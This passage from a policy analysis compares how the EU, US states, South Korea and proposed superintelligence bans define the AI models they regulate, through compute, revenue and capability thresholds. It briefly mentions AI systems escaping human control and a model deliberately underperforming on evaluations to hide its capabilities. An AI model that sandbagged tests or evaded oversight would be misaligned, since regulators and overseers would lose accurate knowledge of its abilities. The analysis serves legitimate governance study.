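A weighted sum lets strengths make up for weaknesses, as the average in the psychometric definition of AGI does. A model with perfect scores in three subjects and zero in science would get 1.63 and pass comfortably. But Hobbhahn and colleagues also propose cheap early tests with minimum scores. Under their illustrative figures, a model that scores below 40% in science is excluded before anyone calculates the total. They present this as a way to save money, but it also prevents some of the odd results that an average allows.

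This test would have sorted Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 better than compute did. But it would give developers a reason to do badly, since a low score would spare them the stricter duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues think that reputation will discourage this, because developers use the same benchmarks to advertise their models. That deterrent is weak for a company that doesn't rely on its scores to sell its model. They would also ban training on the test questions and use the regulator's own results if it got much better performance from the model than the developer did.

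The benchmarks also become outdated quickly. Hobbhahn and colleagues said that the programming test might already be too easy by May 2025. If every leading model gets nearly everything right, they all score about 4.9 and the test can't distinguish between them. The proposal therefore calls for new benchmarks and thresholds every six months. That schedule would be demanding for the Commission, which hasn't yet updated any of its numbers from 2023.

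Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, work on the first layer and try to measure generality itself. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they draw on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. They start with 14 abilities and keep four: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They rate each test question by how much of each ability it requires. A model's level in an ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time.

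Burden and colleagues would define the levels by comparison with people, so that one person in 1,000 could solve a question at level 3 and one in 100,000 could solve one at level 5. Nobody can check the level 5 figure by testing volunteers. They don't set a pass mark or choose a way of combining the four abilities, and they show that both choices affect which models count. Their method should sort the Commission's examples correctly, because a transcription model can't reason about quantities. But a small developer would have to do a lot of work to find out whether it has to write some documentation. The method would be more useful for settling disputes about borderline models than for replacing the 10²³ FLOP threshold.

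In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) points out that a model below the frontier on general tests may still help with a cyberattack, while a highly capable model isn't necessarily high-risk. He proposes combining capability tests with tests for specific harms, such as cyberattacks and weapons. This would identify an older model that can explain how to make a nerve agent. However, the tests for specific harms are much less mature than general benchmarks, particularly for manipulation.

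A model can also be risky because so many people use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this reach, which CADE Project's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* explains as the number of people using a model. Suppose a model unfairly rejects one job applicant in 1,000. If employers use it for 5,000 applications a year, it unfairly rejects about five people, and a tribunal could hear their cases. If they use it for 50 million, it unfairly rejects about 50,000, who may be shut out by every employer they try.

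A model has no users before its release, so its reach can't trigger a safety test before then. Reach also fits awkwardly with the Act's definition of systemic risk, which ties the risk to high-impact capabilities. A mediocre model with 100 million users might cause enormous harm without having such capabilities. The criteria for designation do include reach, so the Commission could try to designate that model, and a court might have to decide whether the definition allows it.

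Compute is the only one of these criteria that a developer knows before training starts. It would therefore make sense to keep using it to trigger early notification, and to base the final classification on capability and danger once people can test the model. The EU already has most of the legal procedures for this, in rebuttal and designation, but both depend on a comparison with "the most advanced models", and the Commission has not said how it will measure those.

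The first layer's definition covers roughly what it should if the aim is to inform companies that build on a model. On its own, the 10²³ FLOP indicator wrongly includes speech and music models and wrongly excludes small but versatile ones. Paragraph 20 corrects the obvious errors but leaves borderline cases undecided. If the aim is to prevent catastrophes, the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold includes too much, because it covers models well behind the frontier, and too little, because it misses efficient ones. The exception for unreleased models is a more serious omission, since neither a better threshold nor designation clearly covers a model that never goes on sale. Models can and do meet both layers' definitions, since many are general-purpose and some model is always the most advanced.

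## Compute and revenue thresholds in US states and South Korea

California, New York, Illinois and South Korea also use training compute to decide which models need the most supervision, but set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. The three states add a revenue threshold for developers, and South Korea adds two conditions about the model itself.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois won't require safety frameworks or audits until 2028.

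### One definition in three states

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, has four definitions that build on one another:

1. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.
2. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations.
3. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to.
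4. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat these definitions almost word for word. The compute threshold is older than all three laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that it matches the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

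California's legislators wanted to track "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also wanted to prevent catastrophes, meaning incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, by helping someone make a weapon, committing serious crimes unsupervised or escaping control. The most advanced models and the models that could contribute to a catastrophe are different groups, though they overlapped heavily when the law passed.

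### Fine-tuning and distillation

All three states count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and releases it, then uses another 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it to write software. The total is now 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model, which was unregulated at launch, becomes a frontier model.

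The outcome is different if a second company modifies the model. Suppose it downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses 10²² FLOP to remove the safety training. The company has no duties in California or New York, where a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Illinois's shorter wording is more open to dispute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that firms which only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers under New York's law.

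A developer can also transfer ability from a stronger model to a smaller one through distillation, which trains the smaller model on the stronger one's outputs. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version of New York's RAISE Act applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute, and also to models distilled from them at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The amended Act has no distillation clause. SB 53 never had one, as JD Supra notes, and neither does Illinois's law.

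Dropping the clause left a large gap. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek took a model with 32 billion parameters and trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger reasoning model, R1. The small model then solved 73% of the problems from a hard mathematics competition. Another model of the same size, which DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning without R1's help, solved 47%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, the rule of thumb from the EU guidelines puts the extra training at

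$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \approx 1.5 \times 10^{21}$$

That is about 1/65,000 of the threshold. New York's original clause would not have covered this case either, because R1 was well below 10²⁶ FLOP and the distillation cost far less than $5 million. But it would have covered larger distillation efforts, which are the most likely to reproduce a frontier model's dangerous abilities.

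### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 32, developers of certain models must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a risk-management system and send the results to the science ministry. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists three criteria for covered models: training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, cutting-edge technology, and a likely widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

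The software industry group BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, stresses that all three conditions must hold. Its comments on the ministry's draft rules, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), also show how the ministry proposed to count compute in August 2026.

| Computation | Three US states | South Korea's draft rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
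| Developer's own fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Preparing the training data | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Work that didn't really improve performance | No exception | Developer may leave it out |
| Training the stronger model that supplied the data | Not mentioned | Unclear |

The exception for work that didn't improve performance could exclude a lot of compute. Laboratories run many experiments that fail, and a developer at 1.1 × 10²⁶ would have an obvious reason to classify some of its work as failed to get below the threshold. BSA is right to complain that the draft doesn't define a real contribution to performance, even though its members might benefit from the vagueness.

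If a company substantially modifies a model and so brings it within Article 32, the draft would also make that company responsible for all the duties. BSA objects that the company can't assess the risks of training it had no part in, while the original developer, whose model was below the threshold, has no duties. The American states usually impose no duties on a company that modifies a model. BSA suggests limiting the company's duties to the risks its own changes create, which seems better than either approach.

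Asia Business Daily reported that no model met the threshold when the ministry drafted it, though the government expected some to do so soon. The claim that no model met it was doubtful, since the research group Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok 3 passed 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025. The ministry either deliberately wrote a definition that covered no existing model or, if Epoch was right, did not know which models its rule covered.

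### What revenue adds

In the American laws, revenue determines how much a frontier developer has to do.

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Trained a model over 10²⁶ FLOP, revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise catastrophic-risk assessments, report on internal use, and pay for annual audits in Illinois |
| Trained a model over 10²⁶ FLOP, lower revenue | Publish basic facts about each released model, report critical safety incidents, make no misleading claims about catastrophic risk |
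| No model over 10²⁶ FLOP, any revenue | None |

The revenue test in SB 53 is meant to limit the top tier to companies the bill describes as "well-resourced", which can more easily pay for a safety team.

Suppose a telephone company with $20 billion in revenue trains a harmless general chatbot, using 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods that are two years out of date. The chatbot knows less chemistry than models anyone can download. The company is still a large frontier developer, because revenue from phone contracts counts as much as revenue from AI, and no procedure lets it show that the model is harmless. This is over-inclusion, but the burden on the company is fairly small. At $2 an hour for a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million, so the company has spent nearly $170 million on training and can afford to write a report. South Korea's rules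 would probably not cover the company, because its technology isn't cutting-edge.

A start-up with a dangerous model is the more worrying case. Revenue is a poor measure of resources for a company funded by investors. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. At the prices above, that would pay for twenty training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. If such a company trained a model that could help someone make a nerve agent, it would have to publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not an assessment of the danger. It would also have to report a critical safety incident, but most qualifying events involve someone getting hurt.

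The first version of New York's RAISE Act dealt with this better because it defined a large developer as one with over $100 million in total compute costs, which would have included a company with rich investors and no customers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test. The first version also had a flaw, because a frontier model had to cost over $100 million as well. If chip rental fell to $1 an hour, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million, and the law would no longer cover it even though it was just as capable.

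The revenue threshold also takes effect late. A start-up that earns $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer in January 2028, possibly a year after it released the model that produced the growth.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to people in the three states, which can include foreign laboratories. But an efficient foreign laboratory can stay below the compute threshold. In July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, one of the best freely downloadable models of its day. It uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3% of the threshold.

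### Models that stay inside the company

The American laws handle unreleased models better than the EU's definition does. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, whether or not it plans to sell anything. Large frontier developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of this risk, by default every three months. At least in California, the rules therefore cover a company like OpenAI that keeps its strongest model for its own researchers.

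New York's RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it would not cover a model built and run entirely in a Texas data centre and used only by staff in San Francisco. South Korea's law may not cover internal models at all because, according to Shin & Kim, it defines an AI developer as someone who "develops and provides AI".

The laws in all three states are less likely to cover a start-up. A start-up that keeps its model in-house and sells nothing will tend to have less than $500 million in revenue, so it has no duty to report on internal use. It also has no duty to publish the basic facts, because that duty applies only when a company releases a model to others. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the threshold, which would bring in a subsidiary of a giant company, but an investor without control isn't an affiliate. Until something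 goes wrong, the laws require almost nothing of a well-funded laboratory that wants to build superintelligence before selling anything, even though this is close to the worst case they could face.

### Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

Llama 3.1, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, falls between the EU's threshold and the others.

| Jurisdiction | Treatment of a model with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| European Union | Presumed to pose systemic risk, unless the developer rebuts this |
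| South Korea | Outside Article 32, however great its impact |
| California, New York, Illinois | Not a frontier model, however rich the developer |

A company that released such a model in both the EU and South Korea would have to meet the EU's stricter duties but would have no duties in South Korea under Article 32. Meta's revenue of well over $100 billion a year makes no difference in the US states, because revenue matters only once a model passes the compute threshold.

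Both results can be reasonable, depending on whether a government wants to watch the frontier or to catch any model capable of serious harm. The EU can also correct its number in either direction. In South Korea, a model that clearly threatens people's lives still falls outside Article 32 if its training took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because all three conditions have to hold. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls compute thresholds a blunt obligation and prefers oversight based on performance. It objects to the burden on business, but the threshold also exempts dangerous models trained with less compute.

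### Most governments have no number

Few other governments have attempted a threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines the EU and nineteen countries, chosen because none hosts a frontier developer. By the end of July 2026, these jurisdictions had 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals that deal with general-purpose AI or its particular risks. Only 42 of them define general-purpose AI or something similar.

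The survey found 52 definitions. Just over two thirds don't mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is what makes a model general. Eighteen define only "generative AI", by the kind of content it produces. Such a definition, like the EU's 10²³ FLOP indicator, can include a program that only makes music and exclude a versatile robot controller. Of the seventeen jurisdictions with a definition, fifteen rely on a written description, a type of output or both. Only the EU and South Korea also use a capability trigger, such as a compute threshold, or a power to designate models.

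Binding laws are the least precise. Fifteen of the twenty have no definition, whereas nearly half of the non-binding documents have one. Schwab and colleagues see this as a mismatch because the most careful wording is in the non-binding documents, where it matters least.

Some of those fifteen laws may not need a definition. A ban on fake sexual images can specify the images without mentioning the model, which is roughly what Schuett advises. A missing definition matters more when a government wants developers to act before releasing a model, because they have to know whether the model is covered. The survey's benchmark for a good definition comes partly from the EU's Act, so the EU was likely to do well against it.

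### Why the number ages

Training compute is a proxy for capability, and three developments have made it a worse one.

The first is more efficient training. Researchers working with Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, efficiency gains would offset the tenfold gap between the EU's threshold and the others in about 27 months, so a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in spring 2027 could match one trained with 10²⁶ at the start of 2025. The halving time could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so offsetting the gap could take from about a year and a half to nearly four years. Efficiency gains can also make a company's newer model better than an older one that took more compute to train. Epoch judged that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5,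 which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025 and which was worse at most things.

The second is distillation, which makes a model's own training cost a poor guide to its ability, as DeepSeek's small model showed. One company still has to pay to train the strong model first, but the threshold measures only what the imitator spent.

The third is extra computation when the model runs. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra did far better at maximum reasoning effort than with none, although its training compute was the same. The American thresholds include the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason for longer, but not the compute it uses to reason once trained, so a user with a large budget can get more capability from a model than its legal classification suggests.

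Together these let followers catch up quickly. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to calculate how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models on sale. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Most legislatures need more than three months to pass an amendment. However, an overall lag doesn't show how far behind a model is in any one dangerous skill, and Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from Kimi's training data.

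One of SB 53's findings is that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may "in the future" pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. If the best closed models can already help with a catastrophe, and a downloadable model matches them three months later, such models are about three months from posing that risk.

The threshold is also becoming more over-inclusive. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will be far behind the 2030 frontier.

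### The case for a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, AI governance researchers who defend compute thresholds, argued in 2024 that training compute should serve as an initial filter for models that need closer scrutiny. A developer knows the figure roughly before training starts and can calculate it in an afternoon, whereas testing a model for dangerous abilities can take weeks. California's law reflects the same reasoning. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and favour simple criteria that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify.

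Compute does well on the first two and less well on the third, as the disagreement over Grok 3 shows. Reinforcement learning may also make compute do less well on the first, because a developer that trains a model for as long as it keeps improving doesn't know the total compute in advance.

A filter also needs a second stage. The American laws have a kind of second stage for models above the threshold, since large developers must assess what their models can do and match their precautions to the results. Models below the threshold are excluded on compute alone. If a California official learned that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could design a pathogen, the official couldn't add it to the law, because the department can only recommend a new definition to the legislature.

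The filter defence is an empirical claim, so evidence could refute it. Suppose evaluators test 50 new models for one dangerous ability, 10 above the threshold and 40 below. If eight models above the threshold and one below have the ability, the filter has caught eight of the nine dangerous models and spared 39 harmless ones from scrutiny. If twelve models below the threshold have it instead of one, the filter has missed 12 of the 20 dangerous models, and being inexpensive to apply doesn't make up for that. A single dangerous model below the threshold would be a reason to lower the number or add a designation power. If the ability regularly appeared below the threshold within months of appearing above it, that would be a reason to stop relying on compute.

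None of these laws requires anyone to collect this evidence. California and Illinois only encourage frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, and New York's Act doesn't do that. People who believe in the filter should want somebody to test a sample of the models it lets through, because otherwise a catastrophe may be the first proof that it has failed.

The US state definitions are nearly right for making the richest frontier companies explain their precautions, though they include somewhat too much and will include more as compute gets cheaper. For preventing catastrophes, they include too little, because they miss efficient and distilled models altogether and the revenue test exempts well-funded start-ups from the most important duties. South Korea's definition includes even less because it adds further conditions, and it is hard to judge before release whether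 a model is "cutting-edge" or will have a "significant impact". Models above 10²⁶ FLOP exist, and some are surely dangerous enough to belong in the target class, so each of the four definitions includes at least some of the models it should.

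## Proposals to ban superintelligence or slow stronger models

The American states let a company train a model of any capability, provided it explains its precautions. Some campaigners and politicians want to ban the most capable systems. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, opposes a ban but wants developers to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

A ban on superintelligence is meant to cover no existing AI system. Most of the proposed definitions cover none or almost none, but the definition in the proposal with the heaviest penalties may already cover products on sale.

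### From a petition to a prison sentence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence statement. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public strongly supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably". The statement doesn't define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context beneath it describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

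An early count by the Future of Life Institute found almost 65,000 signatures on the petition, including those of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The loose wording probably helped, because people with quite different fears could sign. That is fine for a petition, but it means the signatures don't show support for any particular ban.

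Two American bills go further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* a few weeks before the statement came out. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all of three characteristics:

1. It can "operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives.
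2. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", including decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
3. It may be able to "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that might plausibly let it get around human control, which would pose "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

This definition has little effect, because the bill's duties, and its fines of at least $1 million a day, apply to developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that the states use. The Department of Energy would test those systems, advise Congress on whether superintelligence was likely and propose ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalisation. MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, finds only "a handful of small issues" with the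 bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much harsher bill in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it has, or could easily be modified to have, capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks". It also qualifies if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, companies would face a "corporate death penalty", and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

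| Text | Breadth required | Level required | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | "Essentially all" cognitive tasks | Far above every human | None, as a petition |
| 2025 bill | "Most" domains or tasks, plus two other conditions | Human | Government study |
| 2026 bill, first part | "A broad range" of domains or tasks | Human | Prison |

The bill with the harshest penalties has the lowest bar of the three.

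### A law that leaves AGI undefined

Congress used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) four times in Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). The section requires a committee of senior Pentagon officials to plan for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and to study adversaries' efforts to build it. Its list of definitions includes "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. An earlier Senate bill, listed in LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025), would have named the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, but Congress chose the name Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

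The omission does little harm, because the committee only has to write a report and can choose a working definition. The same section also asks for a policy on systems "more advanced than any existing" ones. No system could meet that description once it existed, because it can't be more advanced than itself. The phrase makes sense as an instruction to think ahead, but a licensing law for finished models that used it would apply to no model.

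Leaving "superintelligence" undefined would be riskier in a ban, because the word's everyday meaning is changing. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump said at the United Nations in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". A ban that used the word this way would cover all AI, including spam filters.

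### All tasks, most tasks, a broad range

Supporters of these proposals mainly want to stop anyone from building a system that people could not control. The proposals therefore target systems that could overpower the institutions meant to restrain them.

"Essentially all cognitive tasks" excludes narrow systems, but it could also exclude dangerous ones. AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than any person, and chess programs have beaten world champions for decades, but none of these systems can write a letter. Suppose, though, that a system is better than every human expert at hacking, persuasion, biology and military planning, but worse than a ten-year-old at reading clocks and counting objects in photographs. It doesn't outperform all humans on all cognitive tasks. Because of the word "essentially", a judge could excuse one or two such gaps, but not a dozen, and a developer could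 stay outside the ban by leaving the gaps in place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, has the same weakness in its 2025 definition, which describes AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks".

"Most domains or tasks" allows more gaps in a system's abilities, but the 2025 bill adds two other conditions. A system that can't modify itself doesn't meet the third condition, however capable it is. An obedient system that helped a general seize power wouldn't meet it either, because it would be under human control throughout.

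"A broad range" has the opposite fault. People routinely use chatbots to translate, summarise, program, tutor and draft contracts, and chatbots arguably already match or exceed a typical person across a broad range of such tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders announced the bill on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Had the bill been in force, prosecutors could have cited Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" as evidence. Yet Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, so he presumably doesn't want to destroy today's chatbots. Replacing "match or exceed" with "far exceed", and "a broad range" with "most", would bring the text closer to what its sponsors seem to intend.

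Both American bills are right to include systems that someone could "easily" modify to qualify. A developer couldn't avoid the definition by selling a model without the notes file or software tools that would make it qualify.

### Defining it by what it could do to us

The British bill targets systems that can seriously damage national security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It doesn't compare machines' intelligence with people's. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains that the campaign group wrote the bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. Private members' bills rarely become law. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports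 that more than 70 MPs and peers support this one but that the government doesn't consider it the right approach.

This criterion fits the purpose much better. It includes a system that excels at hacking but is very bad at reading clocks, and it excludes a chess program. It also includes some fairly narrow systems, such as a hacking program that could disable the police and ambulance services. Few people would call that program superintelligent, but legislators drafting a security bill would probably be glad to include it.

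It is hard to determine whether a system could subvert a government. Evaluators can test whether a model breaks into computers or persuades volunteers, but they can still disagree about whether those skills add up to that ability. Only a successful attempt would settle the question, and it might disable the agency that enforces the law. A capable system might also do badly in the tests on purpose. The 2025 bill lists a system's "hiding its true capabilities" among the things evaluators should look for.

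| Mark | Covers narrow systems that outdo people? | Misses a dangerous system with one serious weakness? | Can a developer tell before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at essentially all tasks | No | Probably | No |
| Human level at most tasks, autonomous and able to escape control by changing itself | No | Not for a weakness in one domain, but yes if it can't change itself | No |
| Human level over a broad range | No | No | Often, because present models may qualify |
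| Able to disempower humanity or subvert authorities | Only the dangerous ones | No | No |

The last column matters because the petition, the British bill and the 2026 American bill would all forbid *development*. The 2025 bill wouldn't, but a ban that used its definition would face the same problem. Training takes months, and a model may gain the ability partway through or never. Developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but much less well which skills it will gain. A company could therefore commit the offence without knowing it. Another could announce that it was building superintelligence, spend a billion dollars and produce a model that fell far short. The 2026 bill punishes attempts, which would cover the second company as long as it kept stating its aim.

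### Weapons banned in advance

Governments have often forbidden things that nobody had yet done. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and no country is known to have put one there. A ban like this works best when nobody ever does what it forbids, so a lack of existing examples is not a flaw in its definition.

Older bans also show how an empty definition can go wrong. In 1899, delegates at The Hague expected gas weapons to be projectiles, and several governments, including Germany's, promised not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gases. In April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French lines. Germany's defenders pointed out that the promise didn't cover cylinders, because they aren't projectiles.

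The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 avoids this by defining a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless it is meant for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity suit that purpose. The treaty also lists particular chemicals for inspectors to track. When attackers used the nerve agent Novichok in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, it wasn't on the lists, but it was still a chemical weapon under the treaty. Governments added it to the lists the following year. The British AI bill resembles the treaty's general definition, and it would also need something like the lists.

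A ban can use a definition that nothing yet meets if people can recognise the forbidden thing before it does harm. A scientist knows before starting an experiment whether an embryo will come from fertilisation or cloning, so Britain's cloning ban can stop the experiment. Defining superintelligence as AI that can overthrow governments provides no such early sign, so nobody could use the definition to tell a safe project from a forbidden one until a system met it, when it would be too late.

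Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms they propose with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors measure enrichment and weigh plutonium, treating about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a weapon, so that they can find a violation before anyone has built a bomb. The closest equivalents in AI are chips, electricity and training compute, with all the faults of compute as a proxy. The draft treaty would limit training compute and track chips. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a bill that quotes the Statement on Superintelligence in its findings and would ban the construction of new AI data centres. Inspectors can easily see construction, but the ban would also stop a data centre for cancer research and would do nothing about a better training method used in an existing data centre.

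### A clear core and a doubtful edge

Supporters of a ban have a good general reply to complaints about vagueness. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who devised the rule about vehicles in the park, argued in 1958 that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. A car is plainly a vehicle, and a court can decide about roller skates. Likewise, a system that could outwit every government at once is plainly superintelligent, and an agency can rule on the doubtful systems. The 2026 bill would set up such an agency, advised by a board of scientists. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI forecaster Eli Lifland takes a similar view of a government power to block models. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are hard to avoid but prefers them to trusting the companies.

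The analogy with vehicles is imperfect because cars can turn up at the park on the first day and give the rule easy cases, whereas AI systems improve by degrees. A developer has to pass through the penumbra before reaching the core, so if the ban works, the agency will only ever see doubtful cases. A clear core is therefore of little practical use, and the outcome depends mostly on how the agency decides those doubtful cases.

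Supporters of a ban have also tried to regulate the precursors to superintelligence. ControlAI's Andrea Miotti told The Epoch Times that countries should also "monitor and restrict precursor technologies". According to Roll Call, the American bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions.

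The ability to help design weapons is a sensible criterion, and evaluators can test for much of it, but it also covers some narrow systems. In 2022, researchers at a small drug company reversed the goal of a program that normally avoids toxic molecules, and within six hours it proposed 40,000 of them, including the nerve agent VX. The ability to "deceive humans" is far too broad if it is sufficient by itself, because it would cover poker programs that bluff.

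Critics can reply that a law that can send people to prison must be more precise than this. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the locality. Employers there paid several rates, and the court held that a criminal law is invalid if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". "Human cognitive performance" is unclear in the same way, because it varies from person to person. Trade penalties raise a related difficulty, since a country that faces export controls for building superintelligence will deny it, and its accusers will need evidence that third countries can check.

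I find the critics more persuasive about the penalties than about the ban. An agency could issue licences under a fairly vague standard, say in advance which training runs need one, and reserve prison for people who train without a licence or lie to get one. A developer would always know whether it had a licence. The agency would still need a definition of superintelligence to decide what to refuse, but nobody would go to prison for misjudging whether a system met that definition.

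### Waiting after each big step

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a speed limit instead. In the passage Lifland quotes, the limit would bar the use of "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day version, which may get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

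The proposal doesn't need a definition of superintelligence, because it compares each model with earlier ones. It also doesn't require anyone to predict what training will produce, since the wait begins when the model is finished and people can test it. The comparison doesn't go out of date, as one with a fixed model would. For example, a 2023 open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for six months, and every leading model now fits that description.

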